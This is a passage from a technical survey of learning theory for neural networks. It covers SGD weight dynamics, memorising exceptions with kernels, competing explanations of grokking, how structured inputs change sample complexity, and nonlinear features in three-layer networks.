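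Training on fresh examples can also harm predictions by changing the weights outside the hidden subspace. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, tracked the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to this subspace. Each step of one-pass SGD adds the same input to every neuron's weight vector, scaled by a different multiplier for each neuron. Part of each multiplier depends on the projection z, and this part follows a common pattern across neurons, so many of them pick up the same irrelevant direction at once. Their responses to it don't cancel when the network averages its neurons, which adds variance to its predictions.

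With 1,000 neurons, d = 1,000 and 2,000 examples, the irrelevant parts of the weights had one especially strong shared pattern. Its eigenvalue was about 63, compared with at most about 4 for random starting weights. This pattern accounted for only 5.5% of the variance outside the hidden subspace, but its variance was 40% as large as that of the weights along w*.

Demir and Doğan tested whether it is better not to train these directions at all, using 300 ReLU neurons and d = 300. They froze the irrelevant direction of each weight vector and trained only its length and the part along w*. The test error was lower than with ordinary SGD, although the part along w* grew at a similar rate in both. A further reduced version, with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300, did about as well. Demir and Doğan acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shared patterns, because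 freezing also stopped the irrelevant parts from growing in length. Freezing also requires knowing w*, so it is useful as a diagnostic test but not as a training method.

### Learning a rule and memorising its exceptions

Some labels that look like noise are worth remembering. For example, no rule about English verbs will produce "went" as the past tense of "go". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask whether one network can both learn a rule and memorise facts that don't follow from it. In their model, a label follows the rule sign(w*·x) with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it is a "fact", a random sign independent of the input. The student isn't told which labels are facts.

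The training data are the same as in an ordinary problem where noise has flipped a fraction ε/2 of the labels. But here the student is tested both on applying the rule to new inputs and on reproducing the random labels of the facts it has seen.

A linear student can't both align well with w* and fit the facts well. If it points exactly along w*, it gets half of the facts wrong, and it has to turn away from w* to fit them. With the squared loss, it can fit all its training labels exactly only if n is below d.

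Kernel methods do better because their non-linear part can serve as a separate memory for each example. Two different inputs in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so only the linear part of the kernel connects them. An input compared with itself also gets the full non-linear part. For n examples, the matrix of kernel values is therefore approximately

μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ² I,

where the rows of X are the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and μ₁² and μ² are the sizes of the kernel's linear and non-linear parts. Kernel ridge regression adds a penalty λ to the same diagonal. On new inputs the method behaves like linear regression with a total penalty of λ + μ². On the training inputs there is a difference: the μ² part lets the method store each label, and the λ part makes it give up some of them.

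Farné and colleagues show that the total penalty with the lowest test error is

μ₁² (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If μ² equals this value, the best choice is λ = 0, and the method reproduces every fact while applying the rule as well as kernel ridge regression can. For ε = 0.1, this requires μ² to be 0.94 times μ₁². The kernel of a wide random ReLU network has a ratio of only 0.36, so it needs a positive λ to reach its best test error, and it then fails to reproduce some of the facts. If μ² is larger than the ideal value, the method reproduces every fact but learns the rule less well, and no choice of λ can correct this because λ can't be negative.

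With ε = 0.1 and n = 2.2d, the best kernel ridge regression misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs, while the lowest error any method could reach is 20.1%. The difference grows with more data because the kernel's error falls in proportion to √(d/n), whatever the kernel or penalty, while the lowest possible error falls in proportion to d/n. For n = 100d, the formulas from Farné and colleagues give errors of about 3.1% and 0.7%. The researchers leave open whether a network that learns features could reach the faster rate and still memorise the facts.

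They did test learned features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 photographs of cars, out of 6,144 training images. They trained convolutional networks, froze every layer except the last, and refitted the last layer with different penalties. With random features, the penalty that gave the lowest test error made the network get many of the facts wrong. Features learned by a two-layer network reduced this conflict. With features from a four-layer network, the refitted layer with the lowest test error also got every fact right.

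Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that depth is the cause. The experiment is also easier in one respect than their theoretical model, where facts and rule-following examples look alike. In the experiment, all the facts were pictures of cars, so the image alone showed whether the rule applied.

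## Why can test error fall long after training error has?

In Montanari and Urbani's networks, the test error falls early and rises late, once the network starts to fit the noise. Other networks show the opposite pattern, called grokking, in which they fit their training examples early but predict new inputs badly for a long time before improving.

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this delay in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, to fill in tables of operations on abstract symbols. In one run, they trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations for division modulo 97. The network got almost all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and approached full accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

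The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When the model was learning to compose permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, the training and test curves stayed close together. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, but it can't be essential, because the run on division didn't use it.

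### Easy and hard directions

Montanari and Wang derive a similar delay for a two-layer student with a multi-index teacher. They train only the first layer, by full-batch gradient descent, and let n and d grow with n/d fixed.

Their explanation starts by splitting the hidden subspace in two. Take all the examples that share the same label and the same projections onto the other hidden directions. A direction is hard if the average projection onto it is zero in every such group. The hard subspace is the largest subspace with this property, and the easy directions are those perpendicular to it. (In terms of the generative exponent, hard directions have an exponent of at least 2.)

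For y = z², the only direction is hard, which is also why sliced inverse regression can't find it. For y = z³ − 3z, the only direction is easy. A teacher that adds up two identical neurons has an easy direction, w₁* + w₂*, and a hard one, w₁* − w₂*, because swapping the neurons leaves the label unchanged.

Dandi and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, a wide enough network finds the easy directions in a number of steps that doesn't grow with d. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of steps is enough to find the hard directions, even when the teacher also has easy ones.

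The weights still move during these steps, even if every hidden direction is hard. They adapt to the particular training inputs, so the training error falls a little and the test error doesn't.

### A downhill direction appears

After this first phase the gradient is small, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, determines what happens next. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so a small displacement along it grows. For a single neuron the Hessian has the form

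H = (1/n) Σ g_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where g_i depends on the label of example i and on the neuron's current response to it. The curvature along a unit vector v is therefore the average of g_i (v·x_i)².

The simplest case shows why this can reveal w*. Suppose the weights are tiny, the activation is quadratic near zero, and the loss is a Huber loss that becomes linear for errors above 1. Then g_i is proportional to −min(y_i, 1). For y = z², examples with large labels have large projections onto w*. These examples count most, so the curvature averaged over all inputs is more negative along w* (−0.91) than in any perpendicular direction (−0.52).

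With finite data, the perpendicular directions produce a band of eigenvalues around −0.52. If n/d is too small, the band is wide enough to hide the informative eigenvalue. The standard formula for such matrices gives a critical n/d of about 2.1 in this example. When n/d exceeds this value, one eigenvalue lies below the band, and its eigenvector has a non-vanishing overlap with w*.

Normally the weights start at length 1 and adapt to the data during training, so each g_i depends on the same inputs that appear in the Hessian. Montanari and Wang handle this dependence by noting that the training run so far reveals only a few linear functions of the data matrix, and the rest of the matrix is still as random as fresh data. This lets them calculate, for every fixed step t, the value of n/d above which the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue outside the band and the corresponding eigenvector points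 partly into the hard subspace.

For y = z² and a neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, this value rises during training, from 4.35 at the start to 5.85 after ten steps. Extrapolation gives a limit of about 6.05. Adapting to the training examples makes the Hessian less informative, so when n/d is 5, it points towards w* at first but later does not. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) cites earlier work on quadratic teachers that also found the curvature to be informative only for a limited period.

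### Three thresholds

Montanari and Wang compare the network's threshold with two others. The lowest is the value of n/d above which some method, however slow, achieves weak recovery. The next is the value above which the best known efficient method achieves it. The network's threshold is the late-time limit of the Hessian calculation.

| Learner of y = z², no noise | Threshold in n/d |
|---|---|
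| Any method | 0.5 |
| Best known efficient method | 0.5 |
| One neuron, activation 9(1 − e^(−u²/9)) | about 3.6 |
| One neuron, GeLU activation | about 6.0 |

In effect, the network and the efficient method both compute eigenvectors of a weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. The efficient method weights each matrix by the best possible function of its label. The network does worse because the activation, the loss and the first steps of training determine its weights in this sum, and nothing tunes them for finding w*.

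The single neuron that began to succeed at around n = 6d used the GeLU activation. Runs with the other activation also began to succeed near the predicted value. With five GeLU neurons, runs began to succeed at about n = 3.5d, so extra neurons can help. It is unknown whether the threshold keeps falling as width increases, but it rose slightly when width and dimension grew together.

### How long the delay lasts

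If the Hessian has an informative negative eigenvalue, each step multiplies the overlap with w* by a factor slightly above 1. A random start at d = 5,000 has an overlap of about 0.014, so it must grow 35-fold to reach one half. The number of steps this takes is proportional to log d divided by the growth rate.

Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU neuron at this dimension. The last column of the table is the average growth per step that would produce the observed delay.

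| n/d | Examples | Steps until the neuron finds w* | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | never | none |
| 10 | 50,000 | about 300 | 1.2% |
| 15 | 75,000 | about 100 | 3.6% |
| 17.5 | 87,500 | about 80 | 4.5% |

At n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Then the neuron turned towards w*, and the gap between the losses closed. At n/d = 50 there was hardly any gap, because with that many examples a single neuron can't fit the training set much better than fresh data. Grokking is therefore visible only in an intermediate range of n/d, which matches what Power and colleagues saw when they varied the size of the training set.

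The resemblance has limits. The neuron never memorised its examples, and both losses ended at about 0.6 because one GeLU neuron can't reproduce z². The delay was also much shorter than the thousandfold delay in modular division. Because log d grows slowly, this mechanism can produce a very long delay only in the region just above the threshold, where the growth rate approaches zero.

The theorems cover the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, for one neuron or for very many, with smooth activations and Gaussian inputs. Extending them to the late-time limit also requires assuming that the first phase converges. Montanari and Wang hypothesise that gradient descent then follows the negative eigenvector for about log d steps, which would make the Hessian's threshold the threshold for learning too. They support this with a heuristic argument and the simulations, but leave the proof open.

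### Lazy training first, features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, had already produced grokking with a quadratic single-index teacher. They attribute the delay to the scale of the network's output. A network with a large output scale c starts in the lazy regime and fits the training data with its initial features, but its weights keep drifting and eventually align with w*.

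In Kumar and colleagues' example, the activation is u + εu²/2. The initial kernel favours linear functions, so the network first fits a linear function to labels that have no linear part. This lowers the training error and raises the test error. The test error falls after 1,000 to 2,000 passes over the data, when the quadratic features have turned towards w* and the linear part has faded. They expect this delay when n is well above d but well below the roughly d² examples the kernel would need.

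Increasing c lengthened the delay, and reducing c removed it. A smaller ε, which makes the initial features less suited to the teacher, also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test error.

These runs used no weight decay, and the weights grew during training. This contradicts earlier explanations that grokking happens because the weights shrink. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights had seemed important because they also make training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

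Their account doesn't give a sharp threshold in n or a formula for the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) makes part of the account precise by describing how training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly to a solution with learned features.

### Grokking without feature learning

A delay can also occur when there are no features to learn. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, study a linear student with a linear teacher and no noise. Let Δ be the difference between the student's and teacher's weight vectors. The test error is |Δ|², and the training error is ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the training inputs x_i.

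Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue ν, gradient descent shrinks Δ at a rate proportional to ν. That part of Δ also counts ν times as much in the training error as in the test error. Directions with small ν are therefore the slowest to learn and the least visible in the training error. For n > d, the smallest eigenvalue is about (1 − √(d/n))², so late in training the test error exceeds the training error by a factor of

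1/(1 − √(d/n))².

This factor is 380 at n = 1.11d and about 2 at n = 10d. Levi and colleagues count an output as correct if its error is below a small cut-off. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a very small cut-off, their formula gives a delay between training and test accuracy of about 56,000 steps at n = 1.11d and 41 steps at n = 10d.

The sudden rise in test accuracy comes entirely from the cut-off. Training and test loss both fall smoothly, and the student doesn't change abruptly when its test loss crosses the cut-off. So a late jump in accuracy isn't evidence that a network has suddenly learned something.

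Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are closely related to kernel methods. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) later proved that it can occur in ridge regression. But a linear student can't learn y = z² at all, so slow linear directions can't fully explain the delay in Montanari and Wang's runs.

### A phase transition at equilibrium

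In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) study a network trained with noise added to every step until its statistics stop changing. The final distribution of its weights is that of a Bayesian neural network, which gives each possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well it explains the data. This distribution doesn't depend on training time, and the transition occurs as n grows or the noise falls.

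Rubin and colleagues use the teacher y = z − 0.3(z³ − 3z). With little data, every neuron's projection onto w* fluctuates around zero. At a critical point, values near 1 and −1 become as favourable as zero, and some neurons jump to those values while others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned neurons to droplets in a condensing vapour. Each neuron that aligns reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the rest, so aligned and unaligned neurons coexist over a range of conditions before all of them align.

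They tested this on ensembles of 200 networks, starting from a width of 700, d = 150 and n = 3,000. As they scaled the system up, the transition sharpened and the distribution of projections approached the one the theory predicts. The networks began to learn the cubic part with 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need about 500,000.

The calculation explains the sudden onset of feature learning better than it explains why test error falls later than training error. It replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between the two errors. Rubin and colleagues show that difference only in separate experiments with finite datasets.

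### How to tell the accounts apart

These mechanisms can coexist, and a pair of loss curves won't distinguish them. Each makes a different prediction about the network during the plateau.

| Account | During the plateau | What changes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Negative curvature | The Hessian's lowest eigenvector points towards w* | Distance of n/d from the threshold |
| Lazy training first | Predictions match those of the initial kernel | Output scale |
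| Slow linear directions | Test loss falls smoothly | Distance of n/d from 1, accuracy cut-off |
| First-order transition | Some neurons have aligned, the rest haven't | Noise, n and width |

The teacher y = z³ − 3z would distinguish between the first two explanations. Its direction is easy to find, so a network with an ordinary output scale should find w* within a few steps at any d. A fixed kernel needs about d³ examples to learn it, so a network that starts out lazy should still grok. Rubin and colleagues report that their network groks on a teacher whose direction is also easy to find, so a hard direction can't be necessary for grokking in general.

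The Hessian's eigenvalues alone aren't enough to predict whether a network will grok. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) tracked the lowest eigenvalue in networks learning several tasks at once, and the task with the more negative curvature early in training tended to be learned first. But networks trained without weight decay also had negative curvature, and they never grokked. Montanari and Wang's account depends on the eigenvector's direction, and checking that requires knowing the hidden subspace.

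*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay to a state that the network can leave only when SGD noise pushes it over a barrier. Varying the batch size tests this explanation, because the logarithm of the waiting time is then proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size roughly squares the wait. Montanari and Wang's neuron and Kumar and colleagues' network both grokked under full-batch gradient descent, which has no such noise, so this mechanism can't explain those runs.

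The lazy-training account has the most direct support on the kind of task where Power and colleagues discovered grokking. When Kumar and colleagues reduced only the output scale of a one-layer transformer that grokked on modular addition, the delay disappeared. Montanari and Wang's account gives more precise predictions, but so far only for Gaussian inputs and a known teacher.

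## What changes when the inputs have structure of their own?

Most of the results so far assume Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction. An image sampled this way would look like television static. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other and most of the variation lies along relatively few directions, so the theory may describe data unlike any used in practice.

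This objection also affects the sample counts, because their derivations for both gradient descent and kernel methods assumed that no input direction stands out.

### Images from a few latent variables

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. Yet the distances between neighbouring images suggest that about 14 numbers are enough to say where an image lies among the others. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is about 35 numbers for 3,072 pixel values. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Influence of Data Structure on Learning in Neural Networks*, built a teacher-student model with this property, the hidden manifold model. It draws q independent Gaussian numbers c₁, …, c_q, the latent variables, and computes pixel i as

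x_i = f(u_i), with u_i = (F_i1 c₁ + … + F_iq c_q)/√q.

The coefficients F are fixed, and f is a non-linear function such as the sign. The teacher computes the label from the latent variables, but the student receives only the pixels as input.

The pixels are correlated and not Gaussian, which would normally rule out an exact calculation. But a student neuron responds only to the weighted sum w·x, and a sum of many weakly correlated terms is approximately Gaussian. This holds as long as the neuron's weights don't line up too closely with the coefficients F. When f is the sign function, we can then replace each pixel with

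0.80 u_i + 0.60 ξ_i,

where ξ_i is independent Gaussian noise, without changing how a two-layer student learns under one-pass SGD. Goldt and colleagues call this the Gaussian equivalence property.

In this equivalent model, the student has to recover the latent variables from noisy measurements. With 14 latent variables and 784 pixels, each latent variable affects so many pixels that the best linear combination of pixels misses only about 1% of the variable's variance. With as many latent variables as pixels, it would miss about half. So the student's final test error rises with q/d, the ratio of latent variables to pixels.

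Saad and Solla's equations extend to this model, and the extended equations closely matched a single training run with d = 10,000 and q = 100. As with plain Gaussian inputs, the student neurons first behaved alike and then specialised.

In one comparison of the hidden manifold model with real images, Goldt and colleagues trained students of different widths to tell odd from even MNIST digits. All the students first reached roughly the error of a student with one neuron, and the wider ones improved further only after a plateau. The hidden manifold model produces the same pattern, but Gaussian inputs also produce plateaus, so this similarity isn't evidence for it over the older model with Gaussian inputs.

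In another comparison, 100 networks were trained for one pass over CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and each training image was scored by how often it was classified correctly. Some images were easy, classified correctly in nearly every run, and others were hard, classified wrongly in nearly every run. Inputs from the hidden manifold model also included easy and hard examples, while Gaussian inputs labelled by a teacher did not. These examples disappeared when the labels were shuffled, but they remained when the teacher computed its labels from the pixels instead of the latent variables, so the structure of the inputs was enough to produce them.

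### When the Gaussian substitute gives the wrong answer

Researchers have proved Gaussian equivalence for several models, including random features when n and m grow in proportion to d. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equivalence does not hold for random features when n and m grow like d² and the teacher has only a few hidden directions.

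They explain the failure with a simpler student, which fits a weighted sum of all degree-two Hermite polynomials of the input. Suppose the teacher is h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2. The fitted output is then a multiple of h₂(z) plus many small terms whose sum is approximately Gaussian. The multiple of h₂(z) isn't Gaussian, however large d is. A Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive half the time, but h₂(z) is positive only when |z| exceeds 1, or 32% of the time.

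The squared error depends only on means and covariances, so the Gaussian substitute predicts it correctly if the student was also trained with the squared loss. It can fail if either the training loss or the test loss is different, such as the share of wrong classifications. In simulations at d = 50, Wen and colleagues compared a single-index teacher with one whose quadratic and cubic parts were spread randomly over all directions. The Gaussian substitute gives the same prediction for both teachers. This prediction was right for the spread-out teacher in every case, but for the single-index teacher only when both losses were squared.

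One remedy is to keep the projections onto the hidden subspace as they are and replace only the rest with Gaussian variables. This provably gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of teachers and losses.

### One direction with a larger variance

The simplest structure is a single input direction with more variance than the others. Statisticians often look for high-variance directions first because these tend to predict the label well.

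Suppose the inputs have d = 1,000 dimensions, and their variance along w* is V times their variance in every other direction. The teacher is the normalised Hermite polynomial h₄(z), where z is w*·x divided by its standard deviation, so the information exponent s is 4. The student is a ReLU neuron with a weight vector w of length 1, and its output has the sign needed to fit this teacher.

A random w still has an overlap of about 0.032 with w*. But the neuron responds to w·x, and the large variance along w* makes that direction contribute more to w·x. With V = 100, the part along w* has variance 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, while the other directions together contribute about 1. The correlation between w·x and w*·x is therefore about 0.30. For s = 4, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the cube of this correlation, so it is nearly 900 times as strong as with equal variances.

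Ordinary training can still fail, because the expected squared loss has a term that grows with the neuron's average squared output. This term is the same for every w of length 1 when the variances are equal, but when V is above 1, turning w towards w* increases the variance of w·x. That raises the term, which pushes w back towards the equator.

In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) scale the inputs so that the variance is 1 along w* and 1/V in directions perpendicular to w*. The table below shows the resulting forces on the neuron at the start of training in our example. The last two columns show how many training examples are guaranteed to be enough for two modified training methods, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

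| V | Starting correlation | Push towards w* | Push back | Examples with normalisation | With preconditioning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |

At V = 10 the push back is about 45 times as strong as the push towards w*. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that for s above 2 and moderately large V, up to order d^((s−2)/(s−1)), the overlap of a ReLU neuron stays at order 1/√d throughout training. The result is for the expected loss, so more data doesn't help. This failure occurs even though the high-variance direction is exactly the hidden one.

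Normalisation solves this problem by dividing w·x by its standard deviation before applying the activation, much as batch normalisation does in practical networks. The average squared output is then constant, and only the push towards w* remains. Also multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance matrix, which is called preconditioning, reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about V².

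These counts are upper bounds for gradient descent with very small steps on a fixed training set. With equal variances the bound is d^s, which is d times the d^(s−1) that one-pass SGD needs. The table is therefore better evidence of how much uneven variance helps than of how many examples a real run would take.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure*, ask how large the variance along w* must be for the number of examples needed to grow only in proportion to d. For a polynomial teacher of degree p, kernel ridge regression needs extra variance of order d^(1−1/p), while slightly more than d^(1−1/s) is enough for a two-layer network. For the teacher (h₂(z) + h₄(z))/√2, which has p = 4 and s = 2, the kernel method needs extra variance of about 180 at d = 1,000, while about 32 is enough for the network. For h₄ alone, both numbers are about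 180. So uneven variance also helps methods with fixed features, and the network keeps an advantage only if the teacher has a part of degree lower than p.

### When the large variance lies elsewhere

The high-variance direction, call it v, usually won't coincide with w*. Suppose their overlap is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, at d = 1,000. With preconditioning, the guarantee of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues then has three regimes:

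- If the extra variance is below about 10, it has no effect on the number of examples.
- Between about 10 and 100, a larger variance or a larger overlap between v and w* reduces the number.
- Above about 100, only the size of the variance matters, not the angle.

The angle stops mattering because variation along v dominates both projections, v·x and w*·x. With an extra variance of 1,000, their correlation is 0.95, so a student that finds v can predict most of the label without finding w*. Measuring overlap by the angle between weight vectors would suggest that this student had learned almost nothing.

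Without preconditioning, a large variance in an unhelpful direction makes the guarantee worse than with equal variances. Unlabelled inputs can help because they are enough to estimate v. If the neuron starts at v and v coincides with w*, the guarantee with preconditioning falls to order d examples for any s.

### Clusters and correlated latent variables

In some data, many input coordinates are noisy copies of the same few variables. For example, one biological process can switch on many genes together. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) divide the d input coordinates into N clusters, each with its own hidden sign, +1 or −1. In the simplest version, each coordinate equals its cluster's sign, except that noise flips it with a fixed probability. The label can be any function of the N signs.

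They prove that a two-layer network can learn such a label from a number of examples that grows only like (log d)². Training takes one gradient step on the first layer and then fits the second. The proof treats N as fixed, requires a width of order 2^N, and assumes that the total signal in the clusters grows in proportion to d.

The starting correlation explains why d hardly matters. With three clusters and a flip probability of 20%, a neuron with random weights adds up about d/3 noisy copies of each sign, so its response to each sign is typically about 0.35, whatever d is. If the inputs were 1,000 independent signs and the label depended on three of them, each of those three would contribute only about 0.03. At d = 1,000, the variance along the average of each cluster is about 120, compared with 0.64 in the remaining directions. Clusters are another case of uneven variance, with several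 high-variance directions instead of one.

In simulations, Cornacchia and Massoulié used ordinary SGD to train both layers of a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons on the product of three cluster signs. Once the input dimension d was large enough, the number of examples needed hardly changed with d. By contrast, one-pass SGD needs about d² examples to learn the product of three independent input signs.

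They also trained a small network to identify three types of blood cell from the activity of the d most variable genes. When d was 200 or more, the curves of accuracy against number of examples nearly coincided. This agrees with the theory, but it is an easy test because the three types were already well separated in the data. A label that depends on a product of several latent variables would be a much harder test.

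Latent variables can also speed up learning by being correlated with one another. Bardone and Goldt studied this effect in *Sliding down the stairs* (2024). For a simple illustration, take y = z₁z₂z₃ with random signs, which has leap 3 when the three are independent. Now suppose that z₁ and z₂ agree 75% of the time. The average of z₁z₂ is then 0.5, so

E[y z₃] = E[z₁z₂] = 0.5.

The student can find z₃ straight away. After that, the signal for z₁ is of order 1/√d instead of 1/d, which lowers the leap to 2. If the usual example count for one-pass SGD holds for these inputs, the number of examples needed at d = 1,000 falls from about a million to about 7,000.

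### Independent inputs that aren't Gaussian

Inputs can also have equal variances and no correlations without being Gaussian, such as random signs. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that this often makes no difference. If the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and one-pass SGD runs for a number of steps proportional to d, the overlaps follow the same equations as for Gaussian inputs as d grows. The theorem requires a smooth loss and enough finite moments. The hidden directions and the starting weights must also be spread over many coordinates, so that w·x is a sum of many small terms.

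The result no longer holds if the weights start on a single coordinate. For example, if the teacher is y = z² and a neuron computes (w·x)² with w pointing along the first coordinate, the neuron outputs x₁² = 1 for every random-sign input, while its output varies for Gaussian inputs. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that networks trained on the two kinds of input then follow different equations, except possibly at one learning rate.

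When the inputs are random signs (±1) and the hidden direction lies along a single coordinate, the teacher y = x₁³ − 3x₁ reduces to −2x₁, because x₁³ = x₁. This teacher has information exponent 3 under Gaussian inputs, but here it is linear and about d examples are enough to learn it. The teacher y = x₁² is always 1, so its labels carry no information about the hidden direction.

The small random movements near the equator aren't universal either. Gheissari and Jagannath show this for the teacher y = z³ − 3z + z² with skewed inputs, meaning that E[x_i³] isn't zero. If w* is spread evenly over the coordinates and w is perpendicular to it, then

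E[(w·x)²(w*·x)] ≈ E[x_i³]/√d.

For Gaussian inputs this average is zero. The difference shrinks as 1/√d, but the overlap at a random start is of the same order, so the extra term changes how the search begins.

The universality theorem is of limited use for teachers with s of 2 or more. With these teachers, the student uses nearly all the examples searching near the equator, where its overlap with the teacher is close to zero. In the limiting equations, the student's overlap starts at exactly zero and stays there, so the equations can't be used to work out how long the student takes to leave the equator.

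A short calculation suggests that the power of d still survives when w* is spread evenly. For y = z³ − 3z and inputs with a symmetric distribution,

E[y z] = (E[x_i⁴] − 3)/d,

which is −0.002 for random signs at d = 1,000. A student whose activation has a linear part therefore feels a small constant push. It is of order 1/d, the same as the push from the cubic part at a random start, so it can change the constant factor or the chance of success without changing the order of the signal. This is an estimate, not a theorem.

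### Which exponents survive

With normalisation and preconditioning, the guarantee of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues is, up to logarithms,

n ≈ d/ρ₀^(2(s−1)),

where ρ₀ is the correlation between w·x and w*·x at the start. The information exponent s has the same definition for every Gaussian distribution, however uneven its variances, because it describes how flat the loss is when this correlation is small. But to turn s into a power of d, we also need ρ₀, and it equals 1/√d only when no input direction is special.

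| Inputs | Starting correlation | Effect on the power of d |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal variances | 1/√d | The standard exponents |
| Independent, not Gaussian, w* spread out | 1/√d | Probably none |
| Random signs, w* along one coordinate | 1/√d | s itself can change |
| Variance of order d^β along w*, β below 1 | d^(−(1−β)/2) | d^s falls to d^(1+(s−1)(1−β)) |
| A few clusters with strong signals | Does not shrink with d | Only logarithms of d remain |

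The large sample counts for hard teachers, such as d³ for h₄ under one-pass SGD, are therefore specific to inputs whose distribution contains no information about the hidden direction. The kernel exponents depend on the same assumption. For rotation-invariant kernels and a polynomial of degree p, a variance of order d^β lowers the exponent in the known lower bound from one proportional to p to one proportional to (1 − β)p.

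The ranking of teachers by difficulty is more robust than the exponents. For any fixed β below 1, a teacher with a larger s still has a larger guarantee, although the difference shrinks as β approaches 1. It is unknown how far this extends to teachers with several hidden directions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave open the case of multi-index teachers with uneven variances, as well as the question of whether any correlational query learner could improve on their rates.

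## What do depth and attention add?

In the teachers so far, the hidden features are linear projections of the input, so a first layer can compute all of them. If r stays fixed as d grows, fitting the link function afterwards takes a number of examples that doesn't depend on d, so a third layer could save at most a constant factor. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Computational Advantage of Depth* that this makes these teachers poor benchmarks for depth. To study how later layers build features out of earlier ones, we need a teacher whose hidden features are non-linear.

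### A quadratic hidden feature

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, study the teacher

y = g(q), with q = xᵀAx,

where A is an unknown symmetric d × d matrix and q has mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. No few directions dominate A, so there is no small hidden subspace to find. For example, q can measure whether more than half of the input's squared length lies in a certain d/2-dimensional subspace.

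The student's first layer consists of random neurons that never change. Write u(x) for the vector of their outputs. Neuron j in the second layer computes σ(w_j·u(x) + b_j), and its weights w_j start at zero. The first gradient step makes w_j a multiple of the average of y u(x) over the training examples, so on a new input x′ the neuron receives a multiple of

φ(x′) = average of y_i u(x_i)·u(x′).

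The scalar product u(x)·u(x′) is a rotation-invariant kernel. Averaging the labels against it multiplies the degree-k part of the teacher by a factor c_k of order 1/d^k, so the lowest-degree part dominates. Changing the sign of x leaves the label unchanged, so after we subtract the average label, the lowest-degree part is the degree-two part. In high dimensions q is approximately Gaussian, and g(q) is almost uncorrelated with every quadratic function of x that is uncorrelated with q. The degree-two part of the teacher is therefore a multiple of q, provided g has a linear part. After one step, the second layer has learned the feature q, and the last layer only has to fit a function of one variable.

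The number of examples, n, must be large enough for the signal in φ to exceed the random error. The signal is of order c₂, or 1/d². The random error is about √(c/n), where c is the largest of the factors c_k. With an ordinary activation, c is of order 1, so n must exceed d⁴. If the first layer's activation has no constant or linear part, c is also of order 1/d², and d² examples are enough, which is about the number of unknown entries in A.

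If g is a polynomial of degree p, a kernel method needs about d^(2p) examples. For a cubic g and d = 100, that is 10¹², compared with 10⁴ for the three-layer network with the better activation. Nichani and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks can't efficiently represent some of these teachers. When g is a ReLU and A's eigenvalues are all equal in size, half positive and half negative, a two-layer network can match the three-layer network's error only if its width or its largest weight grows faster than any power of d.

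### From d dimensions to √d to one

In that proof the first layer stays random, so the network learns only one level of features. Dandi and colleagues add a second level with the teacher

y = g(q), with q = (a₁P(z₁) + … + a_rP(z_r))/√r.

The z_j are projections onto r hidden directions, as in a multi-index model, and P is a polynomial of degree k. But r now grows with d, for instance like √d, so finding the hidden subspace still leaves a high-dimensional problem.

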